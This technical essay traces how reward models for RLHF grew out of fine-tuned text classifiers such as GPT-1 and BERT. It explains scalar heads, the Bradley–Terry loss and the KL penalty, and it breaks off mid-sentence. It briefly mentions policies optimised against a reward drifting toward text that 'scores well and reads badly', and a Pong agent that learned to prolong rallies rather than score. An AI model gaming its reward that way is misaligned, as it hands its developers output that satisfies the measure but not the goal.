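# From fine-tuned text classifiers to reward models: how pretrained language models came to carry scalar reward heads

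## Language models, output layers and reward models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, a score. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses so that it gives higher scores to the responses people prefer. They then use the scores to train the language models behind chat assistants. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

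Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, a network that has already learned to predict text. They replace the layer that turns its internal state into predictions with a far smaller layer that has a single output. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most common design. Researchers had already made much the same change to GPT-1 and BERT, two language models from 2018, to turn them into text classifiers.

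### From text to next-token probabilities

In *Lecture 2* of a course built on the book, Lambert uses the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence". One response attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short, blue wavelengths more than long ones.

Software first splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Frequent words have their own entries, and rarer words are split into pieces. A space counts as part of the token that follows it. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation for a widely used software version of the model, shows that "Hello world" becomes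 15496 and 995, while the same words with a space in front become 18435 and 995.

Each number then selects one row of a large table, the input embedding. In the second largest of GPT-2's four sizes, which has 36 layers, each row is a vector of 1,280 numbers. The model adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text and passes the sum through the layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The last layer produces one vector of 1,280 numbers per position, called the hidden state. Everything up to this point is the body of the network.

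GPT-2 is a decoder, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In BERT, which is an encoder, the hidden state at any position can depend on the whole text.

The output layer of a language model is a matrix called the unembedding, with one row of weights for each entry in the vocabulary. To score a candidate next token *v*, the model multiplies the 1,280 numbers of the hidden state *h* by the 1,280 weights of that token's row, *u*ᵥ, and adds up the products. A function called the softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities that sum to one:

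P(next token is *v*) = exp(*u*ᵥ · *h*) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ · *h*)

After "The sky is", a well-trained model assigns a high probability to "blue" as the next token. To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. To find the probability the model assigns to an existing response, the program multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

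### Replacing the unembedding with a scalar head

The hidden state is only a vector, and a different output layer can put it to a different use. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, describes a single body with exchangeable heads, a head being the layer that turns hidden states into whatever output the task needs. A reward model has a scalar head:

r(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *h* + *b*

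Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, *h* the hidden state at the last token of the response, *w* a vector of 1,280 weights and *b* the bias, a single number. In a decoder, only the hidden state at the last token can depend on the entire prompt and response. The classification version of GPT-2 in the Hugging Face library uses the same position, and its documentation cites GPT-1 as the precedent. The code has to find the last token of the text because programs process texts of different lengths together and fill up the shorter ones with padding.

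A scalar head takes the dot product of its weight vector *w* and the hidden state *h*, just as each row of the unembedding does to produce a token's logit, so the head amounts to an unembedding for a vocabulary with a single entry. Pretraining has fitted every row of the unembedding to an enormous number of next-token predictions, but *w* typically starts out random.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) built its reward model on the GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The GPT-2 model's unembedding has 50,257 × 1,280 = 64,328,960 weights, about 8% of its parameters. The scalar head has 1,280 weights and a bias.

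Taking off GPT-2's output layer removes a multiplication but no weights, because the unembedding and the input embedding are the same matrix. In OpenAI's code, of which DagsHub hosts a copy, the program looks up the input tokens in an array named "wte" and multiplies the final hidden states by the same array at the end. The arrays that the code creates hold 708.4 million parameters in the 36 layers, 64.3 million in the shared matrix and 1.3 million in the table of positions, for a total of 774.0 million with the shared matrix counted once. Radford and colleagues print 762 million for a model of the same dimensions, but the code supports the later figure of 774 million. The reward model keeps the shared matrix as its input embedding, so it has all the language model's parameters plus 1,281 new ones, an increase of less than two per million.

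Other language models keep separate input embedding and output matrices, so replacing the output layer with a scalar head discards the output matrix. Even in these models, the new head has far fewer parameters than the rest of the network.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons between responses. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute ratings; choosing the better of several responses is easier. In Lambert's example, the annotator prefers an answer that mentions Rayleigh scattering to one that refers to how light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff".

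A comparison involves two responses, though, and the network scores one at a time. Developers bridge the gap with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *p* and sets the chance that A beats B at *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B). A neural network naturally puts out numbers that can be negative, so the reward model's score *r* enters as an exponent, *p* = e^*r*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^*r*_A then gives

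P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.5 and the vague one 0.5. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 73.1% of the time, and the loss is 0.313. Equal scores would give a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.693, while swapping the scores would give 26.9% and 1.313. Training runs both responses through the same network and adjusts the weights in both the body and the head to lower the loss. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting, in which the network memorises the training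 examples and does worse on new ones.

Training adjusts *w* in the direction of *h*_chosen − *h*_rejected, the difference between the two hidden states. A scalar head can therefore use only distinctions that are present in the hidden states, whether they come from pretraining or from training the body on the comparisons.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 differ by 1.0, just as 1.5 and 0.5 do, so the prediction is again 73.1%. Adding 10 multiplies both strengths by e^10, which cancels from the fraction. The bias *b* cancels in the same way, so comparisons can't determine it. The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the loss gives no basis for ranking a response to one prompt above a response to another.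 Developers fix the zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the original language model. Doubling the scores does change the predictions, since a difference of 1.0 becomes 2.0 and a prediction of 73.1% becomes 88.1%.

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Because it assigns each response a single strength, it cannot represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

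The name "reward model" also covers designs with other outputs. An outcome reward model estimates, at each token, the chance that a solution will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. A generative judge keeps the unembedding and outputs its verdict as text. The scalar head with the Bradley–Terry loss is the standard form, and it descends most clearly from text classifiers.

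### Three stages of training

A typical reward model has three rounds of training behind it, and the output layer changes only in the last.

| Stage | Training data | Output layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large body of unlabelled text | Unembedding: one score per vocabulary entry | Next-token prediction on every token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example responses | The same unembedding | Next-token prediction, usually on response tokens only |
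| Reward modelling | Pairs of responses, one marked as preferred | Scalar head: one number | Bradley–Terry |

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the network to answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and produces what is called an SFT model. Some developers skip this step and put the scalar head directly on the pretrained model. The model they start from, whether SFT or pretrained, is the base model of the reward model.

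The training stages use very different amounts of data. According to Roitman, large language models are pretrained on trillions of tokens. Lambert reports that the supervised fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, contained about 300 million tokens. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on their stylistic tasks with 5,000 human comparisons. A network has therefore processed nearly all of its training text before it is trained on any comparisons.

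### How the score trains a policy

The model that developers want to improve is called the policy. It usually starts as a copy of the pretrained or SFT model and keeps its unembedding, since it has to write. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Unchecked, this tends to end in text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version of Ziegler and colleagues the policy, π, is trained on

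R(*x*, *y*) = r(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)]

where ρ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes a response 20 times as probable as the starting model did, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 of its score. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. It cannot correct a preference that the reward model holds for such ordinary text. If the scores lean towards one way of answering, for whatever reason, training pushes the policy the same way.

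### Ancestry and inheritance

Where did the practice of adding a small new head to a pretrained body come from? And what does a reward model inherit from its base model besides the ability to process language?

When a paper cites earlier work at the point where it describes its output layer, that is good evidence that the layer was copied. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, cite the GPT-1 paper for their random linear head. Similar code is weaker evidence, because a linear layer is the simplest way to get a number out of a vector, and two groups could easily arrive at it separately.

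The cleanest evidence on inheritance comes from experiments that hold the comparisons fixed and change the starting model, since any difference in the resulting scores must then come from the starting model or from chance variation between training runs. Researchers have used theory and smaller experiments on the head itself to study the mechanism, specifically how far training a new layer on top of a pretrained body disturbs what the body had learned. They have also audited released reward models by comparing the scores of models built on different base models. Audits cover the systems people use, but developers who choose a different base model often choose different comparisons and training settings too, so an auditor has to rule those out before attributing a difference to the base model.

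## The classification papers of 2015 to 2019

Replacing the last layer of a trained network first became common practice in computer vision. Engineers took a network trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, gave it a new output layer and fine-tuned some or all of it for their own task. Researchers working on text usually reused only a table of pretrained word vectors as the input layer and trained everything above it from random weights. Most of the method for fine-tuning pretrained language models had already been published when Sebastian Ruder, one of the two inventors of ULMFiT, argued in The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* that ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT-1 were ending the long dominance of word vectors.

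### Dai and Le: fine-tuning a whole language model

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) pretrained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time and updates a running state. They pretrained it either as a language model or as a sequence autoencoder, which reads a document into a single vector and is trained to reproduce the document from it. They then copied the word vectors and LSTM weights into a classifier that predicted a document's label from the LSTM's output at the last token. They trained both the copied and the new weights on the labels, and stopped when the error on held-out documents began to rise.

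Their main test used IMDb film reviews, 25,000 labelled positive or negative and 50,000 unlabelled. An LSTM that started from random weights misclassified 13.50% of the test reviews. Pretraining only the word vectors reduced the error to 10.00%, and pretraining the LSTM as well reduced it to 7.64% with language modelling and 7.24% with the autoencoder. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 8.98% for the language-model version.) The best earlier system had an error of 7.42%.

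Two variations did badly. Training on the labels and on reconstruction at the same time gave an error rate of 14.70%, worse than no pretraining. Predicting the label at every token, with more weight on later tokens, gave 9.17% on the film reviews and 71.6% on a collection of newsgroup posts, where the plain LSTM had 18.0%. The successful version pretrained the model first, then fine-tuned it to predict the label only at the last token.

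Pretraining also made the network easier to train. When Dai and Le enlarged the hidden state, LSTMs with random starting weights broke down on long reviews, while pretrained ones were barely affected. The gain in accuracy, though, depended on how much text was available. On 10,662 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, language-model pretraining without extra text gave an error of 21.7%, compared with 20.3% without pretraining. The error fell to 16.7% only when Dai and Le pretrained the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews.

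On the IMDb reviews, Dai and Le put a hidden layer of 512 units between the LSTM and the classifier, so the head was not yet a single linear layer. In *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), Ramachandran, Liu and Le extended the approach to networks that turn one text into another, such as translation systems. They observed that the half of such a network that processes the input becomes a language model once it has an extra output layer, so they started both halves from trained language models.

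### ELMo: pretrained states as features

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, took the other road. They trained a pair of LSTM language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, on about 30 million sentences. Then they froze the weights. For each word in a new text, their system, ELMo, combined the vectors from the network's three levels into one:

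ELMo = γ (*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂)

The three weights *s* sum to one, and γ scales the result. To fit the combined vector to a task, training could adjust only these few numbers. The combined vector and the usual word vector then went into a separate model built and trained for the task.

ELMo improved the results on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. On SQuAD, where a system has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. On a five-way sentiment task, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 54.7%. Using all three levels of the network instead of only the top one raised the score on SQuAD's development data from 84.7 to 85.2.

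Peters and colleagues explicitly contrasted their method with Dai and Le's. Freezing the language model's weights preserves everything it learned in pretraining, and a small dataset has to train only the task model. But someone has to design that task model, and it starts from random weights. In most cases, though, Peters and colleagues trained the language model a little further on the task's text, still as a language model, before freezing it.

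A reward model descends from the side of Dai and Le, since its training adjusts the body and adds almost nothing on top.

### ULMFiT: three stages and a fear of forgetting

Howard and Ruder (2018) argued in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that fine-tuning a language model was the right idea, but that nobody yet knew how to do it well. They wrote that Dai and Le's method overfitted with 10,000 labelled examples and needed millions of documents from the same domain. They blamed the difficulty of fine-tuning on overfitting and catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network learned before.

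Their method, ULMFiT, has three stages:

1. Train a three-layer LSTM language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
2. Continue training it as a language model on text from the target task, which needs no labels.
3. Replace the output layer with a classifier and train on the labels.

The classifier in the third stage is larger than a scalar head. It has two linear layers with 50 units between them, a design Howard and Ruder took from standard practice in computer vision. Its input joins three vectors: the last hidden state, the average of the hidden states, and their maximum in each dimension. Howard and Ruder added the average and maximum because the sentiment of a review may be clear only from a few words near the beginning, which an LSTM may have lost by the end. This is less of a problem in a decoder such as GPT-2, where the last position can draw on every earlier position directly.

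Howard and Ruder used three techniques to protect the pretrained weights. Two of them adjust the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training changes the weights. Discriminative fine-tuning gives each layer its own rate, which is the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6. If the top layer's rate is 0.01, the next layer's is 0.0038 and the one below that is 0.0015, so the lower layers, which hold the most general knowledge, change least. Slanted triangular learning rates rise from 1/32 of their peak to the peak over the first tenth of training, then fall slowly. The third technique, gradual unfreezing, trains only the last layer for one pass through the data, then the last two, and so on down.

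Howard and Ruder tested various combinations of these techniques on IMDb, TREC-6 (5,500 questions sorted into six types) and AG (120,000 news items sorted by topic). They measured error rates, in per cent, on a tenth of the training data that they had set aside.

| Training of the classifier | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Last layer only, rest frozen | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
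| Whole network at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Whole network, discriminative rates | 5.57 | 6.21 | 5.62 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 6.37 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing, triangular rates | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three techniques | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Freezing the body and training only a new layer did worse than training from scratch on two of the three tasks. A language model's hidden states evidently don't separate question types or news topics well enough for one new layer to distinguish them. Plain fine-tuning of the whole network already achieved much of the gain.

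The evidence for the individual techniques is patchier. On TREC-6 and AG, gradual unfreezing alone did no better than training the whole classifier at once. Adding triangular rates helped a great deal, but Howard and Ruder list no run that uses them while training the whole classifier at once, so it is unclear from these figures whether unfreezing still contributed. Adding discriminative rates as the last step changed the results by about one review in 2,500 on IMDb and two questions in 550 on TREC-6.

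Howard and Ruder also tracked the error during training on IMDb. With ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, the error was lowest after the first pass through the data and then rose, while with ULMFiT it stayed flat or kept falling. They interpreted the rise as forgetting, but also mentioned overfitting, which would produce the same curve. Later theorists studied why fine-tuning disturbs pretrained features.

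ULMFiT became known for a result on small datasets. Howard and Ruder report in their abstract that, with 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. This holds on IMDb when the second stage can also use 50,000 unlabelled reviews. With the 100 labelled reviews alone, it matched a network trained on 10 times as many. On AG, the factors were 50 with 100,000 unlabelled items and 20 without them.

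Training on text from the task itself often helped more than training on Wikipedia. Leaving out the Wikipedia stage raised the error on IMDb from 5.00% to 5.63%, while leaving out the second stage, which used the task's text, raised it to 6.99%. On TREC-6, whose questions are few and short, leaving out the Wikipedia stage raised the error much more, from 5.69% to 10.67%. On the full IMDb test set, ULMFiT's error was 4.6%, compared with 7.64% for Dai and Le's language-model version.

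### GPT-1: one linear layer on the last token

Later in 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model now called GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They named the work of Dai and Le and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own, but their method was simpler than ULMFiT, which they cited as an example of "intricate learning schemes". They replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer transformer decoder with 768-dimensional hidden states, and pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books.

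To make a classifier, they fed the final hidden state at the last token of the input into one linear layer followed by a softmax. A task with two labels needs 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights in that layer. The only other additions were embeddings for a few tokens that mark the start and end of a text and the boundaries between its parts. These embeddings also started as random numbers, and the last token, where the classifier read the hidden state, was one of these markers, which pretraining had never included.

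There was no unfreezing and no separate rate for each layer. All weights trained together, for three passes through the data on most tasks, with a learning rate that rose briefly and then fell in a straight line. Radford and colleagues did keep one safeguard. During fine-tuning the network continued to predict the next token of the training texts, and the total loss was

loss = classification loss + 0.5 × language-modelling loss

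Several later teams tried the same kind of auxiliary loss in reward models.

GPT-1 scored 72.8 on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, beating the previous best of 68.9. It set records on 9 of the 12 datasets in the paper. It fell short on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With only 2,490 training examples, GPT-1 reached 56.0%, compared with 61.7% for an older LSTM system trained on several tasks together.

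To measure what pretraining contributed, Radford and colleagues trained the same transformer on the tasks from random weights. Its average score across eight tasks dropped from 74.7 to 59.9. The drop varied widely by task. The score fell from 82.0 to 30.9 on judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, but only from 91.3 to 84.0 on film-review sentiment. It fell from 56.0 to 53.8 on RTE, where the pretrained model's score was already low.

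In another experiment they copied only some of the pretrained layers and started the rest from random weights. Copying the embeddings helped, and so did each additional layer. Copying all twelve layers gave a gain of up to 9 points on MultiNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. The top layers were therefore useful for more than predicting the next word, so a network that gets a new head keeps useful material right up to the layer beneath it. It may also keep material that didn't help with the task, which this experiment could not measure.

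The auxiliary loss slightly lowered the average score, which was 75.0 without it. It helped on the three natural language inference tasks and on a set of duplicate questions from Quora, but hurt on the other four tasks. Radford and colleagues concluded that the loss helps on larger datasets but not on smaller ones, although RTE, a very small dataset, was among those that gained.

### BERT: a score vector for each choice

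Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) kept BERT as close to GPT-1 as they could so that people could compare the two. The smaller of their two main models has the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-1. The main difference is that BERT is an encoder, which reads text in both directions. Such a network can't learn by predicting the next word, because that word is already in its input. Instead, they picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them and trained the network to predict the originals.

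Because BERT is an encoder, its classifier can read a position other than the last. BERT puts a special classification token, CLS, at the start of every input, and the new linear layer reads the hidden state there. Unlike GPT-1's markers, this token is used in pretraining. Half of BERT's training inputs join two passages that follow each other in a document, half join two that don't, and a small classifier on the CLS state learns to tell which is which. Even so, Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS state isn't a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning.

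Fine-tuning then trains every parameter, again for three passes on the GLUE tasks. The larger BERT scored 80.5 on the GLUE leaderboard, where GPT-1 had 72.8. Some of the gain came from reading in both directions. When Devlin and colleagues pretrained a left-to-right model on the same data, it did worse than the bidirectional one on every task they tried. The gap was half a point on film-review sentiment and nine points on MRPC, which tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases.

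The BERT paper also tested ELMo's approach, freezing the network and passing the outputs of its last four layers to a separate model that tagged names in news text. This scored 94.9, against 95.4 with fine-tuning, so the frozen states were nearly as good for labelling single words. The result doesn't contradict ULMFiT's failure with a frozen body on whole documents, because the networks, tasks and added layers all differ.

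The closest thing to a reward head in any of these papers is in BERT's section on SWAG, a dataset of 113,000 questions about everyday situations. Each question gives a sentence from a video caption and four ways the scene might continue. In one, a girl is crossing a set of monkey bars, and a possible continuation is that she gets to the end and stands on a wooden plank. Devlin and colleagues paired the opening sentence with each continuation and ran BERT on the four pairs separately. The only new parameters were a vector *V* the same length as the hidden state. Its dot product with the CLS state, they wrote, "denotes a score for each choice", and a softmax turned the four scores into probabilities.

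The larger BERT, with 1,024 new weights, reached 86.3% accuracy on SWAG. The SWAG paper's system, which fed ELMo's vectors into a model designed for comparing sentences, had reached 59.2%.

### From multiple choice to pairwise comparison

GPT-1 handled multiple-choice questions in the same way. Radford and colleagues joined the passage and question to each candidate answer, ran the network on each combination separately, and applied a softmax across the candidates. They don't state the size of the linear layer for these tasks, but a softmax over candidates needs exactly one number for each. Every candidate therefore received a scalar score, computed from a hidden state that summarized the question and that answer.

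This differs from ordinary classification, even though both end in a softmax. A sentiment classifier has one hidden state for the review and two weight vectors, *w*₊ for "positive" and *w*₋ for "negative". Leaving out the biases, its prediction is

P(positive) = exp(*w*₊ · *h*) / [exp(*w*₊ · *h*) + exp(*w*₋ · *h*)] = σ((*w*₊ − *w*₋) · *h*)

A multiple-choice system has one weight vector and a hidden state for every candidate:

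P(candidate *i* is right) = exp(*w* · *h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*w* · *h*ⱼ)

Suppose three candidates have scores *r* = *w* · *h* of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Now drop the third candidate. The first two keep their scores, because the network never saw the candidates together, and the probability of the first becomes 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 73.1%. In symbols:

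P(candidate 1 is right) = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use with the same loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right choice.

GPT-1 had already been trained on the Story Cloze Test, which gives the beginning of a short story and two endings, one of them right. It chose correctly 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system. Apart from an auxiliary loss, the training procedure is that of a pairwise reward model, with the beginning of the story as the prompt, the endings as the responses and the right ending as the preferred response. Others could copy the procedure because OpenAI released its code, which reproduces the Story Cloze result according to the notes Hugging Face published with its own version of the program. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also describes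 a version of GPT-2 with a multiple-choice head.

This does not prove that the builders of reward models took their loss from multiple-choice tests. Bradley and Terry's formula was 66 years old when GPT-1 appeared, and a softmax over any two scores leads to it. The architecture, however, needed no invention, because papers published by the end of 2018 already described a pretrained body, a single output, and separate passes for the competing texts.

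A multiple-choice system uses its scores only to pick the best of the candidates it is given, so the scores don't need a fixed zero. A sentiment classifier's score has a fixed zero, at which both labels are equally likely. A reward model is trained like a multiple-choice system, but its users then apply it to single responses, as if it were a classifier.

### The same body, a different random head

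Devlin and colleagues reported that the larger BERT model was sometimes unstable when fine-tuned on small datasets. They therefore fine-tuned it several times from the same pretrained weights, each time with a new randomly initialized classifier and a new order of examples, and kept the run that did best on development data.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much results depend on the initial classifier weights and the order of the training data. They fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds that determine these two factors. The classifier had 2,048 weights, 0.0006% of the network. They combined 25 initial classifiers with 25 data orders on each of the three smaller tasks, and 15 with 15 on the largest. The tasks included CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical,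 and SST, the film-review task.

| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation across runs | Best earlier BERT result | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.9 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 6.1 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 10.1 | 62.1 | 67.6 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 95.1 |

On the three smaller tasks, much of the spread came from runs that failed outright, scoring about the same as always guessing the more common label. With 67,000 examples, the problem almost disappeared. The best scores somewhat overstate BERT's performance. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a score of about 75% has a sampling error of 2.6 points, and the highest of 625 such scores is bound to be partly luck.

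The initial classifier mattered about as much as the data order. On RTE, the standard deviation averaged 6.6 points when Dodge and colleagues varied only the order and 6.7 when they varied only the classifier. Either one alone produced nearly the whole spread. Some initial classifiers also did well on several tasks, even though the tasks have little in common. One set of random weights ranked first of 25 on both CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. The classifier's few thousand random weights can evidently affect how well the 340 million pretrained weights below them adapt.

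Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons, a number in the range where BERT was unstable. Dodge and colleagues didn't test reward models, and GPT-2 with a pairwise loss may well be more stable. But if it behaves at all like BERT, two reward models each trained once on that much data could differ by several points even with identical base models.

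## The first reward models built on pretrained language models, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained neural networks on human comparisons to score the behaviour of simulated robots and of programs playing Atari games. These networks started from random weights. In September 2019, two groups working on text started from pretrained language models instead, one using BERT and the other GPT-2.

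### Reward networks for robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a robot moving or a game in progress. People picked the better clip or called the two equal, usually within five seconds. The reward network scored every moment of a clip, and the sum of those scores, *S*, went into the Bradley–Terry formula:

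P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = e^*S*₁ / (e^*S*₁ + e^*S*₂)

Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and compared the scores to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) allows for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which never falls below 5%, so a single wrong label adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Under the plain formula, a label that favors a clip scored 8 points lower than the other adds 8.0. The paper also averages the scores of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. OpenAI's later papers on text use one network and the plain formula.

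With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, which took less than an hour to collect, a hopping robot learned to do backflips. But the reward network needed new comparisons throughout training. When it learned only from clips gathered at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

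The paper uses the word "pretrain" in a different sense. On the Atari games, the reward network was trained for 200 passes over the first comparisons before the game-playing program began to learn from its scores. The network started with no knowledge from any other task. This was good enough for the robot tasks, where the true reward was a simple function of distances, positions and velocities. A network that scores text has to be trained on the language first, because a few thousand comparisons contain far too little text to learn it from.

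### A summary reward on top of a frozen BERT

Researchers who trained summarisation systems by reinforcement learning commonly used ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE counts how many word sequences from a human-written reference summary appear in the system's summary. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings from an existing dataset of 500 news articles, each with four system summaries and one reference summary. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was between 0.26 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that both ranked the summaries in the same order.

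Böhm and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on the 2,500 rated summaries. It needs no reference, only the article and the summary. An encoder turns each of the two texts into a vector, and a small network with one hidden layer computes the score from both vectors. They compared three encoders:

- a convolutional network that reads each sentence, followed by an LSTM that combines the sentences
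- several kinds of average over the word vectors of each sentence, again followed by an LSTM
- the larger BERT, represented by its hidden state at the CLS token

As an alternative to the small network, they tried a fixed formula that scores a summary higher when its sentences resemble the article's and lower when the summary's sentences resemble one another. They trained each version with two losses, the squared error in predicting the rating and the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of summaries of the same article. Five summaries give ten such pairs. The rank correlations with human ratings on held-out articles and summaries were as follows.

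| Encoder | Small network, squared error | Small network, pairwise loss | Similarity formula, squared error | Similarity formula, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.340 | 0.396 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.266 | 0.325 |

BERT was clearly the best encoder with the small network and the worst with the similarity formula. Its vectors evidently held information about quality that a trained network could extract but a similarity comparison could not. This fits the warning by Devlin and colleagues that the CLS state is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. The pairwise loss gave a higher correlation than squared error in all six combinations.

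The comparison probably overstates what BERT's pretraining contributed, because the small network on top of BERT had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, while the one on top of the other encoders had only 100. The other encoders also used some pretraining, though, since they started from pretrained word vectors.

Böhm and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen because they considered their dataset too small for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning would also have taken a lot of compute, since BERT can read only 512 tokens at a time and they had to run it over longer articles in overlapping windows. Like users of ELMo, they instead trained a new network on the frozen model's states. This made the head large. Connecting two vectors of 1,024 numbers to 1,024 hidden units requires about 2.1 million weights, compared with 1,281 for a scalar head on the GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters.

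The learned reward also improved summaries. Böhm and colleagues used it instead of ROUGE to train the sentence selector of an existing system, which selects sentences from an article and rephrases them. Three people rated the old and new summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The new summary was rated higher for 75% of the articles, and the old one for 15%.

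### GPT-2 with a random linear layer

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the whole network. The team included Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who had worked on the earlier experiments with robots and games, and Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-1 paper. They trained the policy on four tasks: continuing a book excerpt in a positive and happy tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts.

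They built the reward model as follows:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the language model, and have a person pick the best.
2. Copy the language model and put a randomly initialised linear layer on its final hidden state.
3. Rescale the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the language model's own responses.
4. Train the body and the new layer for one pass through the human choices.
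5. Rescale the scores again.

In the second step, Ziegler and colleagues describe the reward model as "a random linear function of the final embedding output" of the language model. They explain briefly that they started from a language model because the reward model needs to understand language. They did not train a version from random starting weights, so their results cannot show how much pretraining contributed to the reward model's accuracy.

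According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a line-by-line review of the code, the new layer produces a score at every token and the program keeps only the last one. The layer's bias starts at zero, and its weights are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the width of the hidden state. In the main model, *d* is 1,280, so the standard deviation is about 0.028.

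The loss extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four responses. If *b* is the response the person picked,

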